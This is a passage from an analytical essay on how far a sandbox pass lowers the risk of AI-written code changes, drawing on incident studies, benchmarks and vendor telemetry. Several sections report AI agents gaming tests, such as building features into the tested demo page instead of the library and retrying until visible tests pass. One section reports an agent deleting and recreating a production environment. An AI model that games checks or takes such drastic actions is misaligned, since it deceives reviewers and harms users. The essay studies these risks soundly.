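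Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*. They studied 119 user-reported failures in three Eclipse plugins (additions to a programming tool), the OpenOffice office suite and the content management system Nuxeo. They judged that 70% would have been extremely hard or impossible to detect before release, and attributed the rest to poor testing. Of the hard or impossible ones, 78% appeared only in the presence of something in the user's environment, such as another plugin, a particular file or a network connection.

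Part of the gap comes from the kinds of software studied. Desktop software runs on users' own machines in many different combinations, while storage software runs on servers that one organisation controls. I think the larger part comes from the difference between reproducing a known failure and finding an unknown one. Suppose a bug appears only after three steps in a certain order with a certain plugin installed. Yuan and colleagues would count it as reproducible with a small test, while Gazzola and colleagues would probably count it as hard to detect because there were too many combinations to try, and both can be correct. When an approver looks at a sandbox pass, nobody yet knows which bug to look for, so the 70% is the better guide to how such bugs stay hidden. However, that figure is a share of escaped bugs, judged by researchers afterwards, and not the share of all bugs that testing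 misses.

### What cloud companies record about their tests

Approvers deal with more than storage programs and desktop applications. Two studies of Microsoft's online services cover incidents from code, configuration and infrastructure together.

*How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, analyses serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Satarin (2023) gives the sample as 152 incidents in slides on the study. Code bugs caused 27.0% of them and configuration bugs 12.5%. The other 60% came from infrastructure, deployment errors, failures in other services and similar causes. A sandbox that runs only the new code would be unlikely to reveal many of these.

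The researchers also noted which kind of automation might have helped in each incident. For nearly a third, they named better tests (tests to replace manual ones in 25.7% and configuration tests in 5.9%). When they classified the main lesson from the same incidents, better testing accounted for only 9.9%, so these figures depend heavily on what the researchers were classifying. Neither classification records whether a test had run and passed, and in each the researchers marked about a third of the incidents "unclear".

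*AutoARTS*, by Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, gives more detail about a larger sample of 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 services of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each incident, 3.6 on average. A bug in a recent code change was a factor in 25% of incidents, missing test coverage in 17%, and both in 11%. So in roughly 44% of the incidents that involved a bug in new code, the reviewers also found that a test was missing. In the other 56%, tests may have run and missed the bug, or the reviewers may not have thought a test would have helped.

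If that 44% holds elsewhere, many bugs escape because no relevant test exists. An approver can look for this gap without knowing m by asking which test would have failed if the change were wrong in a particular way. If nobody can name one, she can discount the pass heavily.

Even a test that runs the faulty code may not detect the fault. In *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022) adapted the tests of two Java libraries to run on data from real use. The adapted tests executed 64% of the faults that the original tests had missed, but exposed only 33% of the failures. A sandbox catches a harmful change only if the condition that triggers the harm is present, the faulty code runs, and a check detects the bad result. If each of these has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the sandbox catches 0.8 × 0.8 ×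 0.8, or about 51%, of harmful changes and misses almost half.

None of this research gives a general value for m, and I doubt one would be very useful, because sandboxes differ so much. Based on published evidence alone, any value of m from 10% to 90% is plausible for an unfamiliar sandbox, so a pass would reduce a 2% risk to between 0.2% and 1.8%.

### What postmortems leave out

All the studies of incidents share a limitation with the six outages in the previous section. They leave out both the harmful changes that staging stopped and the many harmless changes that passed, because neither kind causes an incident and so nobody writes a postmortem about it.

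Outage postmortems alone can't show what share of harmful changes staging misses. Two companies could each have had ten outages last year from changes that passed staging, and their postmortems could be identical. If staging stopped 990 other harmful changes at the first company and only ten at the second, the miss rates were 1% and 50%.

Comparing causes in postmortems has the same problem. Suppose a sandbox catches 95% of 1,000 bad settings and 50% of 60 faults that depend on heavy load, so 50 bad settings and 30 load faults escape. The postmortems would show more failures caused by settings, and a reader might conclude that the sandbox was worse at testing settings, even though it caught a much larger share of them.

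Liu, Lu and colleagues studied serious Azure incidents in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents* (2019). They found few configuration bugs of certain kinds, but warned that their sample was biased because Microsoft's tools remove many types of bug before production. A type of bug may therefore be rare in incident reports because tests catch it well, or because programmers seldom make that mistake. The reports alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

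The sample shrinks again after the incident, because not every incident gets a complete postmortem. Satarin reports that Ghosh and colleagues had to exclude about 35% of the Teams incidents for this reason. Dogga and colleagues report that Microsoft requires postmortems only for severe incidents. They checked 1,241 of them and found that 29% of the cause labels engineers had chosen were wrong.

Postmortems are much better evidence of how misses happen than of how often they happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a sandbox cannot produce a certain condition, and the sandbox will miss every fault that depends on that condition until somebody adds it. An approver can use postmortems to list conditions that a pass may not cover, but should not estimate a probability from the number of postmortems.

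### Records that would supply the miss rate

A company could estimate its own miss rate if it kept a few things that postmortems omit:

- the result of every sandbox run, including failed runs that a programmer or an AI agent corrected before anyone else saw the change;
- a judgement, for each failure or a random sample of them, of whether the change would have caused an incident in production;
- a link from each incident to the changes behind it, even when one of them is months old;
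- a note of whether the relevant test was missing, did not run, or ran and passed.

Suppose that out of 10,000 changes, staging stopped 150 that engineers consider harmful, and 50 that passed later caused incidents. The miss rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. An error in either count can change this estimate substantially. If only 50 of the 150 stopped changes were really harmful, the miss rate is 50%. If all 150 were harmful, but another 50 harmful changes in production haven't caused incidents yet, it is 40%.

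For a routine decision, a company may not need m. It can estimate the risk after a pass from the share of passed changes that caused incidents. If 1,000 similar changes have passed and none has caused an incident, the rule of three puts that risk below about 0.3%, provided that there has been enough time for harm to appear and that the next change resembles the others. The company needs r and m separately when it wants to know what the sandbox contributes, or when it faces a new kind of change for which one of them is probably different.

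A team can also measure the sandbox's miss rate, m, by submitting changes it knows to be harmful and counting how many pass. Faults that engineers invent for this test may be easier to catch than real ones. Changes from past incidents are likely to be harder to catch than average, because an earlier version of the sandbox missed them, unless someone has since added a test for that fault. Trying both kinds would give a low estimate and a high one, and the true miss rate probably lies between them.

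## Changes tuned to the tests and changes unlike earlier ones

Estimates of prior risk and miss rate come from past changes, so they can be wrong for an AI agent's next change. The agent may have kept trying until the tests passed, or the change may be of a kind the company has rarely released. Either way, the approver sees an ordinary pass, but the risk is higher than the company's records suggest.

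### Trying until the tests pass

Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. An attempt is correct 95% of the time on an easy task and 20% of the time on a hard one. Correct attempts always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, the results are:

| Tasks | Correct and passed | Wrong but passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 950 | 5 | 45 |
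| 1,000 hard | 200 | 80 | 720 |

The approver receives 1,235 passing changes, of which 85 (about 7%) are faulty, meaning they do not do what the task asked. Some would cause an incident, while others would only annoy someone.

Now suppose the agent retries every failed task until it passes. Each attempt has the same chances as before, so about 29% of passes on hard tasks (80 in every 280) are still faulty. But all 1,000 hard tasks now pass, instead of 280. They produce about 286 faulty changes and the easy tasks about five, so roughly 291 of the 2,000 passing changes, or about 15%, are faulty.

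When the agent had one attempt at each task, the tests kept most of the hard tasks from reaching the approver. With retries they no longer do, although the tests are as good as before. In the risk formula, m stays at 10% while r rises, because 63% of the agent's attempts are now wrong, up from 42.5%.

Limiting retries helps only a little, since the faulty share is already 9.7% with two attempts allowed, compared with 13% with five. The number of times the agent failed before it passed is more useful, and an approver can often find it in the agent's test logs. In this example, about 7% of the changes that pass on the first attempt are faulty, compared with 24% of those that pass on the second and 28% of those that pass on the third, because a task the agent has already failed is probably a hard one.

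Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the tests sometimes accept wrong answers, drawing more answers until one passes cannot make a passing answer more likely to be right. This caps accuracy, however much computing power the user applies. In their experiments on short programming exercises, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they accounted for the harm from wrong answers that passed.

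The number of failed attempts an agent made is a useful warning when judging its change, but a tidy working log gives little reassurance. In *RigorBench*, Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) contrast an agent that reads the error, forms a hypothesis and writes a targeted fix with one that tries five patches until something passes. Both get the same score on an ordinary test. They argue that the second agent's fix is more likely to hide a defect, which is plausible, but their data give only weak support. The tool that enforced planning, which they had built themselves, produced better results on average. Within each tool, however, tasks with a more disciplined process did not have significantly better outcomes.

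### What the agent learns from a failed test

The example assumed that a wrong attempt always has a 10% chance of passing. But an agent that reads the failure message writes its next attempt to remove that failure. It may repair the underlying mistake, which makes the change correct. If it repairs only the case in the test, the change passes while still being wrong, so the miss rate rises.

Suppose feedback raises a wrong retry's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. The faulty share of all passes then rises from 15% to about 24%. But feedback should also produce more correct attempts. If it also raises the chance of a correct retry on a hard task from 20% to 40%, the faulty share falls back to about 15%. So feedback can leave the approver better or worse off, depending on which effect is larger.

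Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tried to measure this on 449 real tasks from open-source Python projects. One AI system wrote a change for each task, and another wrote a test from the task description. The researchers kept the projects' own tests hidden. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first change passed the visible test in 229 tasks, but 50 of those changes (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model could revise the change or the test up to 15 times using the failure logs. Another 22 changes then passed the visible test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the share of passing changes that failed the hidden tests to 25.5% overall.

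One task was to display certain stored data in JSON, a standard text format. The visible test used one simple value. After feedback, the model's code handled that value but failed on other values in the hidden test, which included one that cannot be written as valid JSON.

The result of 14 out of 22 may mostly reflect how hard the tasks were, rather than tuning, because the model had failed all 22 at first. In the invented example, late passes are also three or four times as likely to be faulty as first-time passes, even though that agent learns nothing from its failures. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the visible test and told the model only whether it had passed, 8 of 14 late passes still failed the hidden tests. The samples are too small to separate the two explanations, and the models are now old.

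In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving agents the same task with and without access to the tests. Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent had to rebuild a working data table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers can install. The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. In six runs, the agents could not use these tests. In 12 runs, they could run them and see the names of failed tests, but not the test code.

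Agents without access to the tests wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. One agent with access never ran the tests and did about as well. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222. In seven of those, however, the agent had put at least one of four main features directly into the demonstration page that the tests ran on. The library's own version of the feature was missing or unused, so a programmer who installed the library would not have received the code that the tests had checked. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused library functions, which left the scores unchanged.

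Models sometimes pass a check without doing the task it is meant to verify, and in those seven runs a near-perfect score hid this. In the other four runs, the agent reached 222 with all four features working in the library, so access to the tests produced a much more complete product. One task and two models are too few to show how common either result is.

More rounds of feedback from visible tests also don't help an agent fix a fault that those tests miss. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 programs, every first version passed the visible tests, so the model made no revisions, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

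Other recent studies find a similar gap between visible and hidden cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI agents had to improve other AI agents. The changes they chose raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on hidden cases from the same pool. One agent sorted tasks by keyword and applied prepared instructions to the categories it had seen. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

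Such a gap alone doesn't prove tuning, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) includes a control for this in a task about designing concrete buildings. Performance fell more between visible and hidden cases for the agents' designs than for the best-known designs, but about half of the extra drop was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. It is sensible to compare an agent's gap with that of a solution nobody tuned, and a company could use older changes by its own engineers for this comparison.

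A pass on tests that the agent wrote for itself deserves the least weight. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages. Stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for stages that failed the agent's own tests. Among stages that passed the agent's own tests but followed a stage that had gone wrong, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. About a tenth of the failures are less serious than they sound, because mismatched names or types and duplicate declarations stopped the hidden tests from running.

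### Passing changes that maintainers or stronger tests rejected

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark with a fixed set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Solutions are scored automatically with the tests that came with each project's own fix. The agent does not see those tests while it works, so faulty passes are mostly a sign of weak tests rather than of repeated attempts to pass them, although some of the tasks may have been in the models' training data.

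METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into open-source projects, to review 296 AI-written changes from three projects, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, without being told which changes were written by humans and which by AI. They would have merged only 68% of the human changes, all of which had actually been merged, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. After adjusting for that, METR found that they would not have merged about half of the AI changes that had passed.

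The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejection rate does not amount to a 50% risk of harm. METR also points out that the agents had one chance to submit, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may well be different today.

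In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked only at whether the changes worked. They used AI to write extra tests for code that the original tests had not run. They also had it write deliberately wrong changes that still passed, then add tests to catch them. To avoid rejecting valid alternatives, they loosened tests that depended on one particular solution. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 AI-written changes that had passed the original tests.

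In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The original test used a password that was already text. Twenty-five changes passed it but would have failed on a password stored as a number. One more test input was enough to find this, without a special environment, as with CrowdStrike's wildcard.

These results also allow a rough estimate of how often the original tests missed faulty changes, though not harmful ones. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. Out of 500 tasks, 394 changes passed the original tests and 311 passed the stronger ones, so the original tests missed 83 faulty changes. Another 106 changes failed the original tests. If all of those were faulty too, the original tests missed 83 out of 189, or 44%. The true rate is higher if the stronger tests also missed some faults, and lower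 if they rejected some correct changes.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to an AI-assisted review and in 9.4% according to human engineers. Others had tests that rejected working solutions over details nobody had asked for. An agent that retries against such a test may rewrite correct code to pass it.

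Newer benchmarks try to capture what a maintainer would reject. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks and marking criteria for projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the benchmark's launch in October 2026, 45.5%. The score combines many criteria, so it is not the percentage of solutions that were correct.

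A change can be unacceptable to a maintainer without being very harmful. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the first version of the benchmark, where the task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see exactly the same text, so behavioural tests in a sandbox could not have revealed the problem. The maintainer blocked the change because of a small latent defect. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would split in two.

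### Human authors and hidden tests

Human programmers also tune their work to tests, so a company's past miss rate already includes some of the effect of that tuning. METR warns against reading its study as a comparison of AI with humans under equal conditions, and neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues gave their tasks to people. The case for discounting an AI agent's pass more heavily than a human's is therefore inferred from the agent's faster retries and narrower knowledge of the system, rather than measured. How much either matters depends on the agent and the task.

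A company can recover much of the lost evidence with tests that the agent never saw. Suppose the team in the example runs independently written tests on its 2,000 passing changes and catches 80% of the 291 faulty ones. Rejecting those leaves 1,767 changes, of which about 58, or 3.3%, are faulty. That is less than half the 7% from a single attempt at each task. The hidden tests can catch faulty changes that the visible tests missed because the retries selected changes only for passing the visible tests.

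The 80% is optimistic if the author of the hidden tests worked from the same incomplete description as the agent. Someone who forgets about overseas orders will leave them out of both sets of tests. Hidden tests also run in the same sandbox, so they cannot reveal a fault that appears only on a cluster larger than the one in staging. If the team reports each hidden-test failure and lets the agent try again, the agent will soon work towards those tests too, and they will no longer be independent. The team then needs to keep some tests in reserve for the final version.

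This doesn't mean companies should hide all their good tests. Ahmed and colleagues also gave the model the project's own tests from the start, and only 13 of the 223 changes that passed them broke something that had worked before. The researchers had no further hidden tests of the new behaviour, so they may have missed some tuning to the tests, but the model solved slightly more tasks than without them.

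A team can find out how easy its tests are to satisfy by trying to pass them with deliberately wrong solutions. Lu and colleagues had each task's author do this while playing a lazy or hostile programmer, much as Yu and colleagues did with AI. Lu and colleagues also ran the agent's new tests on the old code, where those tests should fail. A test that passes on the old code cannot be testing what the change was supposed to add. This check takes little enough effort to run on every bug fix.

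### Which past changes count

Hidden tests help when the agent has tuned a change to the visible tests, but they provide little evidence of whether the company's record applies to that change. A success rate describes a particular group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. The rate is a good guide to the next case only if that case resembles the group.

Suppose an agent at the online shop has made 1,000 changes without an incident. The rule of three puts the risk of another such change below about 0.3%. But 955 of the 1,000 touched only the application code, and 45 also altered infrastructure. If the new change also alters infrastructure, those 45 are the closer comparison, and the same calculation shows only that its risk is below about 6%. If it also moves the order database, which only three of the 45 did, the upper limit is 63%.

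The 63% figure shows how little three successes can rule out. It is not an estimate of the chance that moving the database will cause an incident. No single reference class is correct, because widening the class adds cases but makes them less similar. When the narrow class is nearly empty, the approver needs other evidence, such as how often the company's own engineers have moved databases safely. The agent's 955 successful edits to application code are weak evidence about database moves.

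A change unlike earlier ones can have a higher miss rate as well as a higher prior risk. A company adds tests for the features it has and the faults it has found, so its sandbox is usually best at catching problems like earlier ones. A change can be new in several ways.

**Size.** If each edited line had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of containing a harmful fault, a 20-line change would carry a risk of 0.2% and a 2,000-line change a risk of 18%. Real faults are not independent, and larger changes also create more places where edited parts can conflict. Three files make three pairs, while 30 files make 435. Cognition's results are weak evidence that success on smaller tasks carries over to larger ones better for some models than for others. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 edit 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Eight models scored between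 43.9% and 54.6% on the old version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one, and the model in third place fell to sixth. The new criteria were also stricter, so size explains only part of these differences.

Deleting records, changing permissions and moving data can do damage even when the code works as written. A command that deletes and rebuilds a 50-row test database is harmless in staging, but the same command in production may remove years of orders. A pass in staging confirms only that the command runs. An approver should ask whether the agent has done this operation before on this kind of system, and whether the team could undo it.

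When a change edits both code and infrastructure, a staging environment that keeps its own infrastructure settings tests the new code without the new infrastructure. The change may also edit the pipeline that tests it. For example, an agent that adds a feature and also shortens a slow test job can pass a weaker check than the approver expects.

### Agent changes to code and infrastructure

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied mixed changes of this kind in 26,999 pull requests from popular open-source projects. The pull requests came from two datasets and were created in June and July 2025. In each dataset, only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests were mixed, hence the 45 in 1,000 above. Most of these mixed pull requests altered the files that control automated testing and release.

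Mixed changes tend to be larger, so comparing them directly with ordinary ones would confuse the effect of infrastructure with that of size. The researchers therefore paired each mixed change with one that edited only application code. The two changes in a pair came from the same agent, concerned the same part of the software, and had a similar number of application files. Their projects used the same type of programming language, and either both changes included tests or neither did.

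In the larger dataset, with 687 pairs, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for mixed changes and 3.5 hours for the others. In a statistical model that adjusted for the number of edited lines and the project's popularity, mixed changes took 3.24 times as long to merge. Changes to testing and release files accounted for much of the delay. The typical difference within a pair was much smaller, at about 50 minutes, so some very slow merges strongly affect the result. In the other dataset, with 80 pairs, there was no significant difference.

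How often people reviewed the changes may explain part of the disagreement. In the smaller dataset, 56% of the agents' mixed changes entered the project without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. In the larger dataset, 43% did. Mixed changes were the riskier type, but they did not reliably get closer attention. People reviewed 73% of human programmers' mixed changes, about the same share as their ordinary changes. For agents in the smaller dataset, people reviewed 36% of mixed changes and 52% of ordinary ones, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

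The study does not show that mixed changes fail more often. It covers only changes that people merged, and a long wait may be due to a difficult change or a busy maintainer. Soualhi and Suleiman did not follow the changes into production. Their data are also least informative about the largest changes, where a past record is least helpful. GitHub does not supply complete file lists for very large pull requests, and the researchers could not find a suitable match for about 30% of the mixed changes in the larger dataset. The study does support treating mixed changes as a separate reference class, because they are so rare that they barely affect an agent's overall success rate.

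### The AWS incident with Kiro

An agent can also do something nobody had thought to keep records of. In December 2025, an AWS service for tracking cloud costs went down in one region. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times published its report on 19 February 2026 and Amazon replied the next day.

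Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Employees had also told the newspaper about a second outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false".

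Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The access controls allowed the tool to delete the environment, and, if the report is accurate, the agent decided to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But companies often grant broader permissions than necessary and rely on experienced people not to use them in drastic ways. An agent's record of ordinary code edits gives little reason to trust it in the same way. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, so that a second person checks such a decision whether an engineer or an agent makes it.

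Neither Amazon nor the press reports mention a sandbox test of the deletion, so the incident is an example of an unexpected action, not of a mistaken sandbox pass. A pass applies only to the tested change and offers no protection when an agent with access to production can take a different action there.

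## What happens when the number of changes rises

A company that approves more changes can have more incidents even if it holds every change to the same standard. Suppose each approved change has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident, as in the earlier example of a typical change that passed a good sandbox. The company should then expect 1,000 × 0.2% = 2 incidents per 1,000 changes. If the changes fail independently, the chance that none of the 1,000 causes an incident is 0.998 to the thousandth power, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one incident is about 86%.

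| Approved changes | Expected incidents at 0.2% each | Chance of at least one | Risk per change that would keep the total at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 20 | almost 100% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 200 | almost 100% | 0.002% |

The expected number of incidents doesn't depend on whether changes fail independently. If one mistake tends to spoil several changes together, the company gets more quiet months and some much worse ones.

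Total incidents stay constant only if the risk per change falls by the same factor as the volume rises. Testing alone may not achieve that. If 2% of changes are harmful, a sandbox that misses 10% of them leaves a risk of about 0.2% after a pass. Offsetting a tenfold rise in volume would mean cutting that risk to 0.02%, so the sandbox could miss only 1% of harmful changes. But if one harmful change in 50 does harm only under a condition the sandbox lacks, the risk after a pass can't fall below about 0.04%. The company would then need changes that are safer before testing, or a way to limit the damage from each incident.

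Some companies' volumes have already grown this much. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. If the risk per change stayed constant, a standard that allowed one incident a week in May would allow about twelve a week in September. Some of those merges may be research code that no customer uses, so the real effect could be much smaller. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes a milder case, in which Spotify would have to at least halve its risk per change to keep incidents from rising.

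A count of changes can also exaggerate the growth in risk. If a programmer splits one 300-line change into ten smaller ones, the count rises tenfold but the amount of new code stays the same, and each piece should be less risky than the whole. So the growth in risk also depends on whether AI changes are smaller than human ones, and whether each is more or less likely to do harm.

### Google's comparison of AI and human changes

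The best evidence on both points comes from Google. Tran and colleagues analysed 3.52 million changes that the company's programmers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026.

Google's tools record the source of each changed byte as someone writes code. Most other studies have to guess from finished code whether AI wrote it, and detectors for this work poorly on code from models they were not trained on. The researchers traced the recorded bytes to the version that entered the codebase, so AI text that a programmer deleted before submission did not count. A 40-character line with 30 characters from AI counts as 75% AI-generated. By this measure, the share of C++ changes that were mostly AI-generated rose from 28% to 60% over the year.

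The method can't classify every line, such as one that AI wrote and a person partly rewrote. It also groups simple autocompletion with agents that write whole changes, and combines several generations of models. The results therefore describe AI assistance at Google over a year rather than the performance of a current agent.

The 3.52 million changes cover all languages, but the comparisons of size and outcome cover only C++:

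| C++ changes | AI-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 89 | 33 |
| Median files touched | 3 | 2 |
| Median share of new code | 83% | 60% |
| Build failures, relative to human changes | about 1.3 | 1 |
| Reverts, relative to human changes | about 0.9 | 1 |

A build failure means that the automated system cannot turn the code into a working program or that the code fails one of the system's checks. A revert is a later change that undoes an earlier one. AI changes had more frequent build failures before release, but programmers reverted them slightly less often afterwards.

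If AI changes that passed the checks were individually riskier than human ones, programmers should have had to undo them more often, but they didn't. This is more striking because the median AI change had 2.7 times as many lines, and the reliability ratios aren't adjusted for size. Per line, AI code may have led to only about a third as many reverts as human code, but this figure is rough because it divides an overall rate by a ratio of medians.

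The higher build failure rate fits this result. AI changes may contain more faults at first, but of a kind that automated checks catch easily, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. In the risk formula, r may be higher for AI changes while m is lower. But the study is observational, and programmers may also give AI easier tasks, which would produce fewer reverts even if AI were no better at any given task.

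### What a revert rate leaves out

Reverts are a convenient but rough measure of incidents. The code history records every revert, but a team can also respond to a faulty change by writing a correction or switching off a feature flag, and neither counts as a revert. Large changes may be especially hard to undo once other programmers have built on them. Teams also revert some harmless changes because they have changed their minds or another team was not ready.

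The comparison also favors new code, which made up more of the AI changes. If nothing uses the new code yet, as with Google's quota check, a fault in it may appear long after anyone would think of reverting the change that introduced it.

Some harmful changes are also never reverted. Over the year, the compute use of functions written largely by AI grew about 5% more than that of human-written ones, and their memory use grew about 8% more. One cause was that the AI code copied data unnecessarily. An extra 5% will not trigger an urgent alert, but across enough changes it could use up the spare capacity a service needs on a busy day.

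The lower revert rate also came after closer review. AI changes received 1.92 times as many blocking comments, which the programmer must resolve before submitting, and took 1.19 times as long to merge. The study therefore doesn't show that AI changes would do as well at a company where nobody reads them.

Even if reverts were a perfect measure of harm, their total could rise while the average change became safer. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, all by people, and reverts 1% of them, or ten. A year later it makes 2,000 a month, of which AI writes 1,200. If it reverts 0.9% of the AI changes and 1% of the rest, it makes about 19 reverts (10.8 + 8). The average change is 6% less likely to be reverted, but the number of reverts has almost doubled. With this mix, total reverts rise whenever volume grows by more than about 6%. Spotify evidently planned for this, since InfoQ lists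 rollback capacity among the things the company adapted to its higher volume.

### Surveys and telemetry from other companies

Google's review is unusually strict and its automated checks are unusually extensive, so evidence from other companies matters too. For years the standard source was the annual survey by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, but there is no 2026 edition. Circei (2026) wrote in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA had announced this in September and wanted to work faster than a yearly survey allows. He runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly.

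The latest DORA report, from 2025, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). People who used more AI tended to report better code and greater personal effectiveness, but also more instability in software delivery. DORA's stability measures include the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate, which is the share that teams had to make unexpectedly because of a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025). Because these measures are rates, a rise in the number of deployments would not by itself explain the result, which suggests that each deployment became somewhat riskier.

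The size of the effect is hard to convert into a change in the failure rate. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 results are in standard deviations, which measure how much respondents differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would add half a percentage point to the failure rate if the standard deviation were five points, but 0.2 points if it were two. The survey answers also describe an earlier period of AI use. In Coelho's interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026), Riggins, a journalist, recalled that 61% of developers in the 2025 report had never interacted with an AI agent.

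A separate DORA report, *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), predicts temporary instability when a company adopts AI. InfoQ (2026) describes the report's sample calculator, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. This increase is an assumption that users can replace, not a finding, but it helps show the effect of volume. A company with 1,000 deployments a year and a 5% failure rate has 50 failures. If it doubles its deployments and the rate rises to 6%, it has 120, and 50 of the 70 extra failures come from volume alone.

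Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers two years of telemetry from the systems that about 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams use for their work. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work and AI spending. As AI use grew, the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled (up 242.7%), while developers merged only 16.2% more pull requests. Volume therefore explains very little of the increase in incidents in this dataset.

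The company's newer figures are very different. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which draws on the latest 12 months, reports that incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, but monthly incidents rose by 125.4%. If both figures cover the same teams, the number of pull requests must have almost doubled (2.254 ÷ 1.145 ≈ 1.97). That growth alone would have nearly doubled monthly incidents. The average time to repair a problem also rose by 25.8%. Together, the increases in monthly incidents and repair time imply that teams spent about 2.8 times as many hours a month with an incident open.

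Faros concludes that individual changes may be safer than they were during the early adoption of AI. That holds only if the 243% increase in the earlier report and the 14.5% increase in the later one start from the same baseline. If the 14.5% is a rise over the past 12 months, it comes on top of much of the earlier deterioration, and changes are now slightly riskier than at any time before. The article does not make clear which is right. The two reports are only a few months apart, so the measure evidently depends a great deal on the choice of period, and neither number is a safe forecast for another company.

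Faros also benefits if readers are worried. A content marketer wrote the article, which ends with an offer to demonstrate the product. The article argues that adding reviewers and checks only treats a symptom, and that companies should instead give the AI better context and guardrails, which is closer to what Faros sells. The telemetry may still be accurate, but Faros chose which results to publish, and outsiders can't examine the rest.

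Another vendor, DX, found more variation between companies. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that change failure rates had become more volatile, with many organisations moving three percentage points up or down against an industry benchmark of 4%. These rises and falls can cancel out in an average. A company whose rate rose from 4% to 7% would have 75% more failures for the same number of changes.

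Surveys of managers are weaker evidence than any of this. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed 200 technology leaders. Faros reports that 94% rated AI code above human code at the point of review, and 78% said production incidents had increased. Both answers would be accurate at a company where each change had improved slightly and the number of changes had doubled. The 78% counts a company with one extra incident the same as one with a hundred, and it doesn't account for the number of changes. Few of these leaders are likely to have compared AI and human changes directly, so the 94% is mainly evidence that managers trust AI code.

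### Why the findings differ

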